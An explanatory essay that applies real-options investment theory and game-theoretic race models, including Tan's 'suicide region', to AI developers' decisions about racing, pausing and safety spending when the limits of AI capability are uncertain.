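# How uncertainty about AI capability ceilings affects racing, pausing and safety spending

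## What a capability ceiling is and which decisions depend on it

For more than a decade, AI developers have improved their models largely by training bigger ones with more data and computing power. Nobody knows how far this can go. Capability may level off at some unknown point, or it may keep rising until AI can remake or endanger the whole world. Companies and governments still have to decide how fast to build, whether to slow down or stop, and how much to spend on safety. Their beliefs about the limit affect all three decisions.

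Suppose a developer is deciding whether to build a data centre that will cost $10 billion, including chips (all figures are illustrative). If the larger models trained there turn out much better than today's, the centre will earn $25 billion. If they turn out about the same, it will earn $4 billion from running the models the developer already has. The centre's expected earnings are the average of these two amounts, weighted by their probabilities. At even odds, that is $14.5 billion, so the developer should build. If the chance of much better models is below about 29%, expected earnings are less than the cost, and it should not. Two directors who agree on all the costs and earnings can therefore vote opposite ways because they disagree about how good larger models will be.

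Real forecasters split in a similar way. In the panel survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, some participants attributed the rapid construction of data centres to a bubble, while others expected better AI agents to raise companies' revenues dramatically without adding staff.

### Four questions about the limit

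People who argue over whether AI is "hitting a wall" usually conflate four questions, and a person can answer yes to one and no to another without contradiction.

A capability ceiling is a level of AI capability that no current or foreseeable method can pass, regardless of spending. A stall in one method is therefore weak evidence of a ceiling. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had roughly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts data it has not seen. GPT-4o scored 127 for capability and o3 scored 149, a difference due in large part to reinforcement learning, a later training stage that rewards successful answers. Someone tracking only pretraining loss would have wrongly concluded that capability had reached a ceiling.

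The decisive level is the capability at which AI could give its owner lasting dominance or cause a worldwide catastrophe. A ceiling above that level offers little protection, because either could happen before AI reaches the ceiling. If the ceiling is lower, AI could still become as large an industry as electricity, and its accidents could still kill people, but no company or state would win permanent control by reaching the ceiling first.

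Policy also depends on how fast capability is approaching whatever limit there is. Two governments may agree that AI will reach the decisive level but want different policies because one expects it in three years and the other in thirty.

A plateau is a period in which capability stops rising or nearly stops. It may be a ceiling or only a delay. The best recent example began in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. GPT-4 scored 126.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models). No released model beat that score for almost a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus reached 126.5. The difference was far smaller than the measurement error. In June 2024 the highest score was still only 130. The July 2026 edition of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* described GPT-4's time at the top as a record run.

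In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, and one of them scored 136.6. The index had gained less than four points in fifteen months, then gained more than six in three months. In early 2024, an observer could not have told from the scores alone whether progress was delayed or had reached a ceiling.

### The probability p

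Write *p* for the probability an actor gives to capability reaching the decisive level. The usual short name is "the probability of no ceiling", which is slightly loose, because a ceiling above the decisive level also counts towards *p*. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 60% chance that a ceiling exists, and an even chance that such a ceiling lies below the decisive level. Then

p = 1 − (0.6 × 0.5) = 0.7.

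This calculation assumes that developers keep building until they reach either the ceiling or the decisive level. So *p* describes what the technology permits, not whether people will choose to stop. It also doesn't specify when either level would be reached, so the question of speed needs a separate answer. Each actor makes its own judgment of *p*, and two companies can assign it different values after seeing the same test results.

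Three decisions depend on the capability ceiling. The first is how fast to develop. Racing means developing as fast as possible and accepting added risk to stay ahead or catch up, while pacing means limiting speed so that safety work can keep up. The second is whether to pause, or stop capability development for a time. A pause is valuable partly because of what the developer may learn while waiting. The third is the level of safety spending, meaning the money, staff and computing power used to lower the chance of harm rather than to raise capability.

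If *p* is close to zero, developers who race gain customers, those who pause lose them, and safety spending addresses familiar problems such as fraud and bad advice. If *p* is close to one, the same three choices affect who will hold lasting power and whether a catastrophe happens. Most actors put *p* somewhere in between, so they may give up a lot to pursue power that AI could not provide or to prevent a disaster that could not have happened.

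### Rivals and waiting times

A developer with no rival can choose by expected value alone. When there is a rival, the best choice depends on what the rival does, and the standard tool is the Nash equilibrium. This is a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing only their own. The table gives one developer's payoffs in two small games. The rival's payoffs mirror them, and the equilibria depend only on the order of the numbers.

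| Game and choice | If the rival paces | If the rival races |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prisoner's dilemma: race | 4 | 2 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: pace | 3 | 1 |
| Coordination game: race | 2 | 2 |
| Coordination game: pace | 3 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, whatever the rival does, a developer earns one point more by racing than by pacing. Both developers therefore race and get 2 points each, although they would have got 3 each if both had paced. A promise to pace does not help by itself, because each side does better by breaking it.

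The coordination game differs in a single entry. A developer that races while its rival paces earns 2 instead of 4, perhaps because the lead does not make up for the added danger of moving faster. Pacing is now the best reply to pacing, and racing is still the best reply to racing, so mutual pacing and mutual racing are both equilibria. If a developer thinks its rival will pace with probability *x*, it expects 1 + 2*x* from pacing and 2 from racing, so it should pace if *x* is above one half. Credible evidence that the rival will hold back can therefore change the developer's choice, which it could never do in the prisoner's dilemma. Which of the two games real developers are in depends on the payoffs, and the payoffs depend on *p*.

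A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event, such as a discovery or a disaster, happens, given that it has not happened yet. With a hazard rate of 10% a year, the chance of the event within five years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. This is less than 50% because each year's 10% applies only to the cases in which the event has not yet happened.

### The evidence in late 2026

Most evidence indicates that AI is not on a plateau now. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the scores of reasoning models that set records between September 2024 and June 2026, and found that they rose 14 points a year on its capability index, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. An April 2026 report by Epoch AI had looked for a similar acceleration in four measures of capability, and found one in the index and some of the others.

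Extended to 12 November 2026, the line gives a score of 168, with a 90% prediction interval from 164.5 to 174.1. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 that week, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put its score at 174, against a previous record of 169, but cautioned that it was "just one data point". Epoch AI had also just changed its scoring method, which moved the scores of stronger models by about one point on average. A shift of that size is far too small to turn the rise into a plateau, but it could move Fable 5.2 across the interval's upper edge, so the case for a new acceleration is weak.

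Progress in pretraining, the method sceptics most often thought exhausted, has also sped up. OpenAI published the prediction error of 13 base models (models before any later training) on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times faster. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the figures as rare support from inside a closed laboratory. They come from one company and one kind of text, and the faster period covers less than a year. Still, they are hard to reconcile with the Stanford AI100 study, a long-running review of the field. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, summarised that study the same month as finding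 that scaling is hitting limits.

None of this settles how high capability will go. Nobody has identified which level on Epoch AI's scale would be decisive, and a trend that has risen for two years can change in the third. The boldest extrapolation comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic. He points to more than ten years of evidence for scaling laws, the regularities that link computing power to capability. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he expects AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" if those laws hold for "only a year or two longer". His forecast depends on that condition, and so does the value of the company he runs.

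Outside experts give much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, gave 2047.

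These numbers give only a rough hazard rate, because they are medians of separate answers. Multiplying them gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. This implies a hazard rate of about 1.7% a year up to 2039 and about 2.6% a year from then to 2065.

A system that outperforms most professionals might give nobody lasting dominance, so the 80% is not an estimate of *p*. Another question in the survey is a little closer to *p*. Experts put the chance that AI's impact by 2040 will rank with the rise of humans at 11% on average, and superforecasters put it at 8.5%. The panel may also be slow to adjust its forecasts. Its median forecasts for the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026 were between three and four hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached three hours and six minutes before the survey closed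 in May.

The most useful reason to doubt a general rise in capabilities is the choice of tasks in the tests. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to verify and open-ended tasks. They had leading AI agents conduct open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. This matters for *p* because many forecasts of explosive progress assume that AI will soon do AI research itself. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, also disputes that assumption.

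Other tests fit the pattern. Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch AI's index. But when Hong (2026) tried them on Epoch AI's real tasks in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, both fell short of the standard the organisation expects of its employees. In July, Epoch AI also reported that models struggled to learn from experience in a complex board game. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, with important gaps where it falls well behind people.

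So there may be several ceilings at different heights, one for each kind of task. Whether a low ceiling matters depends on which skills the decisive level requires. Weakness at open-ended research offers little protection if a catastrophe takes only programming and hacking skill, where success is easy to check, but it could keep AI below the decisive level if lasting dominance takes years of original science. The present gap could equally be another delay like the one with GPT-4, and the tests on open-ended work are too new to show a trend.

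### Limits that are not ceilings

Many obstacles can slow AI or its effects without limiting what it can do. Slow adoption is the one people most often mistake for a ceiling. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, that AI is like electricity and the internet, whose use spread long after their invention. Their 2026 essay with Bommasani gives an example from medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years.

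Slow adoption and a low ceiling both cut revenue for the developer with the data centre, but they have very different effects on safety. A ceiling below the decisive level rules out the worldwide catastrophe, but slow adoption by hospitals and law firms does not, because a single developer or attacker with a sufficiently capable model may be enough to cause it.

Chips, money and electricity are limits on inputs. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. A slower supply of chips, a loss of investors' confidence or a long wait for a grid connection would delay larger models, and could produce a plateau that looks like a ceiling from outside. But more factories, capital, power stations or more efficient training methods can end such a plateau. A developer that mistakes a shortage for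 a ceiling will set *p* too low and may cut its safety work shortly before progress resumes.

### Why a higher p does not settle the matter

It is tempting to conclude that a developer who becomes more confident in continued progress will race harder. The prize is more likely to be real. But the catastrophe is more likely to be possible too, and for the same reason. A small formula keeps the two apart. Let *B* be what a developer expects to gain from racing through a better chance of reaching the decisive level first, and *D* what it expects to lose through the added chance of catastrophe. Both matter only if capability gets that far. Let *C* be the ordinary commercial gain from speed if it does not. Then

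gain from racing = p(B − D) + (1 − p)C.

With *B* at 20 and *C* at 2, in arbitrary units, a *D* of 10 makes the gain 2 + 8*p*, so every rise in *p* strengthens the case for racing. If *D* is 30, the gain is 2 − 12*p*. Racing is then worthwhile only while *p* is below one sixth, and any further good news about scaling is a reason to slow down. Two developers who agree exactly on *p* but differ on *D* can therefore respond to the same news in opposite ways. The formula does not yet include the rival's response.

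## When one developer should wait and when it should build

The developer with the $10 billion data centre had to build at once or not at all. Most developers can instead keep the site and decide next year, when they know more. They hold a real option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to make an irreversible investment later. This option has value, and a developer who builds today gives it up. The theory is simplest for a developer with no rival, because the risk that a rival takes the market first makes waiting less attractive.

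Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) describes a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 now. Next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, at even odds. With a 10% discount rate, the factory is worth $1,100, so building now gains $300. But an owner who waits a year and builds only if the price rises expects to gain $386 in today's money. The extra $86 is the value of being able to choose later. It would disappear if the owner could get the $800 back, because then building early would risk nothing.

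By waiting, the owner also loses the first year's revenue. If the factory cost less than $642, that loss would outweigh the risk of a fall in price, and the owner should build at once.

### The investment trigger

In Pindyck's example, all the uncertainty ends after a year. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, solved the case in which the uncertainty never ends. A firm can pay a fixed cost *I* at any time for a project worth *V*. It knows *V* today, but *V* changes at random. The volatility, σ, is the standard deviation of *V*'s percentage changes over a year.

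Suppose the firm plans to invest when *V* reaches some level *C*. It will then gain *C* − *I*. A higher *C* means a larger gain, but the firm will wait longer for it and may never get it. McDonald and Siegel show that a dollar received when *V* reaches *C* is worth (*V*/*C*)^β today, where β is a number greater than one. The firm therefore picks the *C* that maximises (*C* − *I*)(*V*/*C*)^β. The best choice, the trigger, is

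V* = I × β/(β − 1).

If the firm raises its trigger by 1%, the present value of a dollar received there falls by about β%. Dixit, Pindyck and Sodal (1997), in *A Markup Interpretation of Optimal Rules for Irreversible Investment*, compare choosing a trigger to setting a price, where charging more earns more on each sale but reduces the number of sales. When β is low, the firm loses little by holding out, so it should demand a large markup over cost.

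The value of β depends on volatility and on two rates:

β = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √{[(r − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2r/σ²}

Here *r* is the risk-free interest rate, and δ is the yearly cost of waiting as a share of *V*. Formally, δ is the return investors require from owning the project minus the rate at which they expect *V* to grow. For a block of flats, it would be the rent the owner misses by not having built.

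Pindyck sets both rates at 4%, which reduces the formula to β = ½ + √(¼ + 0.08/σ²). At 20% volatility, β is 2 and the firm should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. At 40% volatility, β falls to about 1.37 and the firm should wait until the project is worth about 3.7 times its cost. At that volatility, a developer should not yet build a data centre that costs $10 billion and is worth $30 billion.

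That result depends heavily on δ. The table keeps *r* at 4% and gives the trigger for three costs of waiting.

| Yearly cost of waiting (δ) | Trigger at 20% volatility | Trigger at 40% volatility |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 4% | 2.0*I* | 3.7*I* |
| 8% | 1.4*I* | 2.3*I* |
| 20% | 1.1*I* | 1.5*I* |

An AI developer's δ is high if customers who sign up elsewhere will not come back, or if the price of AI services is falling while the site stands empty. Both seem likely, so the lower rows are probably the better guide, and the 3.7 is closer to an upper limit than a recommended value.

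Random drift is also a poor description of a ceiling, which would cut *V* suddenly. McDonald and Siegel solved a version in which *V* can drop to zero at any time. If nothing else changes, a higher chance of collapse lowers the trigger, because *V* grows more slowly on average and the firm gains less by waiting. But while nobody knows whether a ceiling exists, *V* is an average over both possibilities, so every year without bad news should raise it. If that rise exactly offsets a 10% yearly chance of collapse, their equation gives a trigger of about 4.2*I* at 20% volatility and 4% rates, compared with 2*I* with no chance of collapse.

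*Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* compared the theory's trigger with the capacity decisions of Canadian copper mines, and found that it explained both the size and the timing of their investments well. Few firms calculate the trigger, but McDonald (1998), in *Real Options and Rules of Thumb in Capital Budgeting*, found that some seemingly arbitrary rules, such as refusing any project below a high rate of return, come close to the best policy. Copper miners can estimate volatility from a long record of prices, whereas AI developers have only a few years of revenue, nearly all of it from a period of rapid growth.

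### Why bad news makes waiting worthwhile

A simpler example, again with illustrative figures, includes the ceiling directly. A data centre costs 100 and will be worth 300 if there is no ceiling and 20 if there is one. The developer puts *p*, the probability of no ceiling, at 0.5 and discounts at 10% a year. Whatever it does, it will learn in a year whether there is a ceiling.

Build now: 0.5 × 300 + 0.5 × 20 − 100 = 60

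Wait, then build only if there is no ceiling: 0.5 × (300 − 100)/1.1 ≈ 91

Waiting is better by about 31 on average. In half of all cases, it saves the developer from a loss of 80, which raises the average payoff by 40. In the other half, it delays a gain of 200 by a year, which lowers the average payoff by about 9.

Building now makes an expected profit whenever *p* is above 29%, as it did for the first data centre. But it beats waiting only when *p* is above about 81%. A developer who is 75% sure there is no ceiling should therefore wait, even though it expects a large profit from building today.

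Bernanke (1980) showed in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* that an investor should commit only if delay costs more than the expected mistake, which is the probability that news will reveal a mistake multiplied by the size of the mistake. In the example, delay costs 9 and the expected mistake is 0.5 × 80 = 40, so the developer should wait.

The rule does not include the size of the possible success. Bernanke called this the "bad news principle" in his 1983 version. Maoz (2004), in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*, explains why good news cancels out. Once good news comes, the developer will own the data centre and earn the same profits from then on, whether it built today or waited. The two plans differ only in what happens before good news comes, or if it never does.

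The principle is exact when delay costs a fixed sum. If waiting a year costs the developer only 9 in lost earnings, the advantage of waiting stays at 31 even when the prize rises from 300 to 3,000. With discounting, a bigger prize makes delay more expensive, but so slowly that the prize would have to exceed 980 before the developer should build at once. The value of the bad outcome matters far more. If the data centre were worth 82 under a ceiling instead of 20, the developer would have no reason to wait.

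The huge profits that some people expect from advanced AI are a weak reason for a developer without rivals to hurry. The developer should give more weight to what it would lose if the models stopped improving.

Which outcome counts as bad depends on the loss in question. McDonald and Siegel open with the example of a government considering a canal through the Everglades, the Florida wetlands. The government can always dig later, but it cannot restore the wetlands once it has dug. For a developer worried about a worldwide catastrophe, the irreversible loss would come if there is no ceiling, so it has a reason to wait for news about safety even when *p* is high.

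Bernanke points out that uncertainty affects the decision only if something is likely to reduce it soon. In the example, if a year's wait might reveal whether there is a ceiling but otherwise leaves the developer where it started, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of finding out is above 15%. A developer that doesn't know whether a ceiling exists and has no prospect of finding out should build.

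### When only building reveals the ceiling

The main objection to waiting is that a developer who stops training larger models may learn nothing about what they can do, and if it has no rivals, nobody else will find out for it. A copper miner, by contrast, can watch the price of copper while the mine stays shut. During the plateau after GPT-4, a year of watching the scores would not have revealed that reasoning models were possible. In the example, if the year brings no news, waiting only delays the gain of 60 by a year, which lowers its present value to about 55.

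Pindyck's *Investments of Uncertain Cost* (1992), a draft of a paper he published in 1993, separates two kinds of uncertainty about a project's cost. Technical uncertainty is about how much time, effort and material the project will take, and the firm resolves it only by doing the work. Input-cost uncertainty is about the prices of labour and materials, which change whether or not the firm is building.

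Uncertainty about a project's cost favors starting now if only building can resolve it, and can favor waiting if time will resolve it. Suppose a project will pay $2.80. Its first stage costs $1, and there is an even chance that it will then need a second stage costing $4. The expected cost is $3, so the project fails the usual test. But a firm that pays for the first stage and gives up if it needs the second expects to gain 0.5 × $2.80 − $1 = $0.40, so it should start. Suppose instead that a project pays $3.20 and costs $3 today, but next year will cost either $2 or $4, which are equally likely. Starting today gains $0.20, while waiting and building only if the cost falls gains an expected $0.60 (Pindyck ignores interest here).

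He also calculates the size of each effect for a project with a payoff of 10 and an interest rate of 5%. With no uncertainty, the firm should start if it expects the work to cost less than about 8.9. If technical uncertainty is so large that the standard deviation of the cost equals the expected cost, this limit rises to about 13.8, so the firm should start even if it expects to spend somewhat more than the project will pay. Input costs with a volatility of 20% a year lower the limit to about 4.9.

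AI development involves both technical and input-cost uncertainty. Developers don't know how much computing power a given capability requires, or whether any amount is enough, and they don't know what chips and electricity will cost. Pindyck concluded that uncertainty tends to discourage large industrial projects and encourages investment only in cases such as research and development, where technical uncertainty is much greater. A frontier training run resembles research, but the data centre that houses it is more like an industrial plant, so a developer may be right to hurry with experiments while delaying construction.

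Even a pure research project can be worth postponing. *'Reverse Hysteresis'* (Weeds, 1999) models a single firm whose research produces a discovery at a constant hazard rate, while the discovery's market value rises and falls. The firm should wait until that value is well above the break-even level for research. It must do research to make the discovery, but it can follow the market without doing any. Similarly, a developer can learn about demand for AI by waiting, even if it can learn about the ceiling only by training.

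A developer can make a practical compromise by investing in stages. Suppose the developer in the two-outcome example can run a pilot that costs 20, takes a year and reveals whether there is a ceiling. It then builds only if there is no ceiling, and the plan is worth 91 − 20 = 71. If the developer would learn nothing by waiting without a pilot, this plan is better than both building now (60) and waiting (55). The developer should be willing to pay up to about 31 for the pilot.

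Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, applies similar reasoning to companies that adopt AI. A pilot is better than waiting exactly when what the company learns is worth more than the pilot costs. Tewari also finds that expecting faster progress can justify delaying full deployment, if a system installed today would capture little of the later improvement. A developer choosing chips has the same problem when a much better generation is due next year. As evidence that firms do wait, Tewari cites Gandhi and colleagues (2026), who found that companies whose workers were more exposed to generative AI cut investment after a widely used AI assistant came out in late 2022.

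A pilot's value depends on its reliability. For an AI developer, the natural pilot is a smaller training run whose results it extrapolates to a larger one. If the pilot in the example were right only 80% of the time, the plan would be worth about 45, less than building at once. For the plan to be worth at least as much as building at once, the pilot would have to be right at least 91% of the time. That is hard for a small run to achieve, because a ceiling just above its scale may not show up in its results.

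### A plateau in the GATE model

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a simulation of how AI automation could change the world economy, models that problem explicitly. A single imaginary planner with no rivals decides how much to invest in AI. More investment produces larger training runs, which can automate a larger share of the tasks people do for pay. The automation curve relates the size of a training run to the share of tasks it can automate. In the basic model, the planner knows this curve in advance.

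In an optional extension, the planner no longer has that knowledge. It starts with a list of possible curves and a probability for each. Only one curve reaches 100% automation. Each of the others matches it at first, then flattens at a lower share. While training runs are small, the planner sees the same results whichever curve is true. It can rule out a plateau only by training a model large enough to pass the point where that plateau would begin.

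Suppose, for illustration, that the planner gives a 25% chance to a plateau at 40% of tasks, 25% to a plateau at 70%, and 50% to full automation. Once a model automates more than 40% of tasks, the planner rules out the first plateau, and its confidence in full automation rises to 67%. Further progress does not change the planner's beliefs until a model passes 70%, when the planner becomes certain of full automation.

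Epoch AI expects a planner facing this uncertainty to invest less, or later, than one that knows the curve. Part of the reason is that money spent on AI may earn much less than hoped, and a risk-averse planner gives extra weight to outcomes in which people end up poorer. But the planner also expects to learn from larger runs, which gives it some reason to invest early.

The extension is biased, however, because the true curve always reaches full automation. Epoch AI designed the model to study the transition to AI that can do every task, so the planner's fear of a plateau is always mistaken. Simulations of this kind can estimate the losses from too much caution, but not the losses that caution would prevent if a ceiling turned out to be real.

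### What a developer can undo

The two-outcome example assumes that the developer loses 80 of the 100 it spent if AI hits a ceiling. If it could recover 82 instead of 20, it would have no reason to wait, so the value of waiting depends on how much of an AI investment the developer can recover.

A developer can resell its chips, but it may get little for them if AI in general stops improving, because other developers might want fewer chips at the same time. Pindyck's survey of irreversible investment describes the same problem for a steel plant, which the owner can sell to another steel company, but only for little if demand for steel has fallen. A developer that fails through its own mistakes could still sell its chips to competitors at a fair price. Pindyck adds that even new computers resell for well below their purchase price, partly because buyers suspect a defect. Buildings and power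 connections should keep more of their value because they have more uses outside AI. The electricity and staff time spent on a training run can't be recovered, though the finished model can still earn money.

Long contracts for computing power can be harder to get out of than ownership, since the buyer may have nothing to sell. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026), conditions or termination rights apply to $213.8 billion of the company's total, about a quarter. Anthropic is also renting the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to youraireference.pages.dev (2026), which draws on CNBC's reading of a SpaceX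 prospectus. Either side can end that agreement with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic is committed to only about $3.75 billion at any one time. Such a clause makes it much safer to go ahead early, but the owner can also leave, and Anthropic might then lose the capacity when it needs it most.

Developers can also pay someone else to bear the risk of building early. *Anthropic's S-1*, by Augment, describes a reported deal, worth about $36 billion, in which a separate company would borrow money to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom, a chip company, would support part of the chips' resale value. Such a deal may make it rational for the developer to build early, but lenders and suppliers bear the loss if AI capability hits a ceiling.

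Revenue is much easier to reverse than these costs. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that the company's revenue had been growing tenfold a year, and at that rate would reach $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. Because data centres take a year or two to build, Anthropic would have to order computing power long before it knew whether the growth would last. If it ordered $1 trillion worth a year and revenue came to only $800 billion, he said, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. Anthropic therefore buys less than its most optimistic forecast would justify, and accepts that it may have to turn customers away. The danger exists even if AI capabilities never reach a ceiling, because Amodei thinks a forecast that is "off by only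 a year" could destroy the company.

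## How fear of a rival reduces the value of waiting

In the two-outcome example, waiting a year is worth 91 to the developer and building now is worth 60. But waiting is worth 91 only if the opportunity still exists when the year ends. Suppose that building now secures the prize, while waiting risks losing the whole market to a rival. If that risk is 10%, waiting is worth about 82 and the developer should still wait. At about 34% the two plans are worth the same, and above that the developer should build now.

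The risk of losing the prize that the developer should accept while waiting depends heavily on *p*, the probability of no ceiling. The 34% threshold applies when *p* is 0.5. If *p* is 0.4, the developer should wait unless the chance of losing the prize is above 56%. If *p* is 0.7, a 9% chance is enough to make building at once the better plan. The same rival can therefore lead a developer with a high estimate of *p* to build at once without changing the plans of one with a low estimate.

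### Preemption

A real rival makes the same calculation, so each side's fear of preemption increases the other's. Preemption means acting early to stop a rival from acting first. Suppose *p* rises slowly as good results come in, and both developers plan to build when it reaches 81%, the point at which a developer with no rival should stop waiting. If the first to build takes everything, each would do better to build a day before the other. Both can foresee this, so they plan to build earlier and earlier, until they would be building at a *p* of 29% and only breaking even. At that point, competition has eliminated the value of waiting and all of the expected profit.

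Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, showed that when two firms compete to adopt a technology first, the threat of preemption makes leading and following equally profitable. If leading were worth more, the second firm would move slightly earlier to take the lead. This result does not hold in general for three or more firms. They also found that if a firm gains little by going first, both can adopt the technology late, which is better for both.

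### A rush or a long wait

*Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, working paper 2000, journal article 2002) combines preemption with the value of waiting. As in Weeds's single-firm model, discovery comes at a constant hazard rate and the value of the discovery fluctuates. But here two firms can each pay to start research on the same invention, and the first to succeed gets a patent while the other gets nothing.

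The firm that starts first is the only one doing research for a time. But its start sets off a race, because the second firm now has less reason to wait when waiting may lose it the invention. Weeds found two kinds of equilibrium. In a rush, one firm starts early for fear that the other will, and the second follows later. In mutual delay, neither firm wants to set off the race, so both wait longer than a lone firm would and then start together. Weeds compares mutual delay to a long-distance race in which the runners stay in a pack until one sprints for the finish.

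An earlier draft, Weeds (1999), gives worked examples in which a research project costs 1 to set up and 0.4 a year to run, the interest rate is 5% and the hazard rate is 0.2 a year. The table shows how valuable the patent must be before each firm starts. For comparison, a lone firm breaks even when the patent is worth 3.25.

| | Volatility 15% | Volatility 30% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Lone firm starts | 5.20 | 8.12 |
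| Rush: first firm starts | 3.48 | 4.11 |
| Rush: second firm starts | 5.25 | 6.48 |
| Mutual delay: both start | not an equilibrium | 10.6 |

At 15% volatility, the first firm starts when the patent is worth only 7% more than the break-even value, whereas a lone firm would wait until it was worth 60% more. At 30% volatility, the two firms can both wait until the patent's value reaches 10.6, well beyond the point at which a lone firm would start. A rush is still possible, but Weeds expects firms to settle on the equilibrium that is better for both, and calls it "somewhat irrational" to start only because the other might. This expectation seems optimistic for companies or governments that distrust each other.

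A higher hazard rate makes a rush more likely, because a head start is then more likely to decide the race. In the extreme case, where discovery follows almost immediately, the first firm starts at break-even. A developer's view of timing therefore matters as well as *p*. A rival's head start could decide the race if the decisive level is a year or two away, but there is plenty of time to catch up if it is decades away. Weeds also suggests that with more than two firms, a rush would involve "little or no delay" beyond break-even, which is worrying for an industry with several leading developers.

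In this model, uncertainty about the patent's value allows both firms to delay. Both know that somebody will eventually make the discovery if research continues. The model therefore fits large swings in the demand for AI much better than doubt about whether the decisive level is possible at all.

### Tan's "suicide region"

In Weeds's model, a firm can lose no more than the money it spends. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, December 2025, revised May 2026) adds the possibility of a shared catastrophe. Tan wants to explain why the United States and China are speeding up AI investment even though both acknowledge that it could end in global disaster.

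Two countries compete to deploy AGI. The first to deploy, the leader, pays a cost *I*. With probability π the AGI is safe and worth *V*, of which the follower gets a share *S* and the leader gets the rest. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each country *D*. (Here *D* is the full cost of the catastrophe, before multiplying by its probability.) The expected payoffs are

Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

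Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

Suppose *I* is 10, π is 0.6, *S* is 0.1, *D* is 100 and *V* is 50. The leader expects 27 from the prize, loses 40 to the risk of catastrophe and pays 10, which totals −23. The follower expects 3 from the prize and loses the same 40, which totals −37. Leading is better by 14. If *D* were 1,000, the totals would be −383 and −397, and leading would still be better by 14. Both countries expect the same loss from catastrophe, so *D* cancels out of the comparison.

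Setting the two payoffs equal gives the preemption threshold, the value of *V* above which a country would rather lead than follow:

V_P = I / ((1 − 2S)π)

In the example, it is about 21. The survival threshold is the value above which the leader expects to gain from deploying at all:

V_S = (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

The survival threshold is about 93. Tan calls the range between the preemption threshold of 21 and this level the "suicide region". In this range, a country expects to lose by deploying but to lose even more if its rival deploys first. Doubling *D* raises the survival threshold to 167 but leaves the preemption threshold at 21, so a worse catastrophe enlarges the region without making countries more cautious.

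Tan infers that a "warning shot", a serious accident short of global ruin, would not slow the race by itself. That follows if the accident only convinces both countries that a catastrophe would be worse than they thought. But it would probably also convince them that AGI is less likely to be safe, and the probability that it is safe, π, doesn't cancel out of the preemption threshold. If π fell from 0.6 to 0.3, the threshold would double to about 42, because a leader who deployed AGI would be less likely to win anything.

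With more safety research, at a π of 0.9, the thresholds are about 14 and 25. This makes the dangerous region far smaller, but countries will also deploy for a smaller prize.

Tan proposes two ways to change the payoffs directly. A regulator could require the leader to post a bond, which it would forfeit if it deployed AGI without independent safety certification. If the winner takes everything, the bond would have to be 2*D* to make the leader as cautious as the two countries together should be, and Tan admits nobody could post that much. The other way is to share the prize, and in the example the follower would need about 44% of it. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) builds on Tan's model with a voluntary scheme that would use part of the race's surplus to speed up safety research.

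### Where the value of waiting went

Tan presents the model as an answer to a puzzle in real options theory, which predicts that extreme uncertainty makes investors wait. Yet volatility appears in neither of the model's thresholds. The survival threshold is the ordinary break-even point, without the markup for volatility that McDonald and Siegel's trigger includes.

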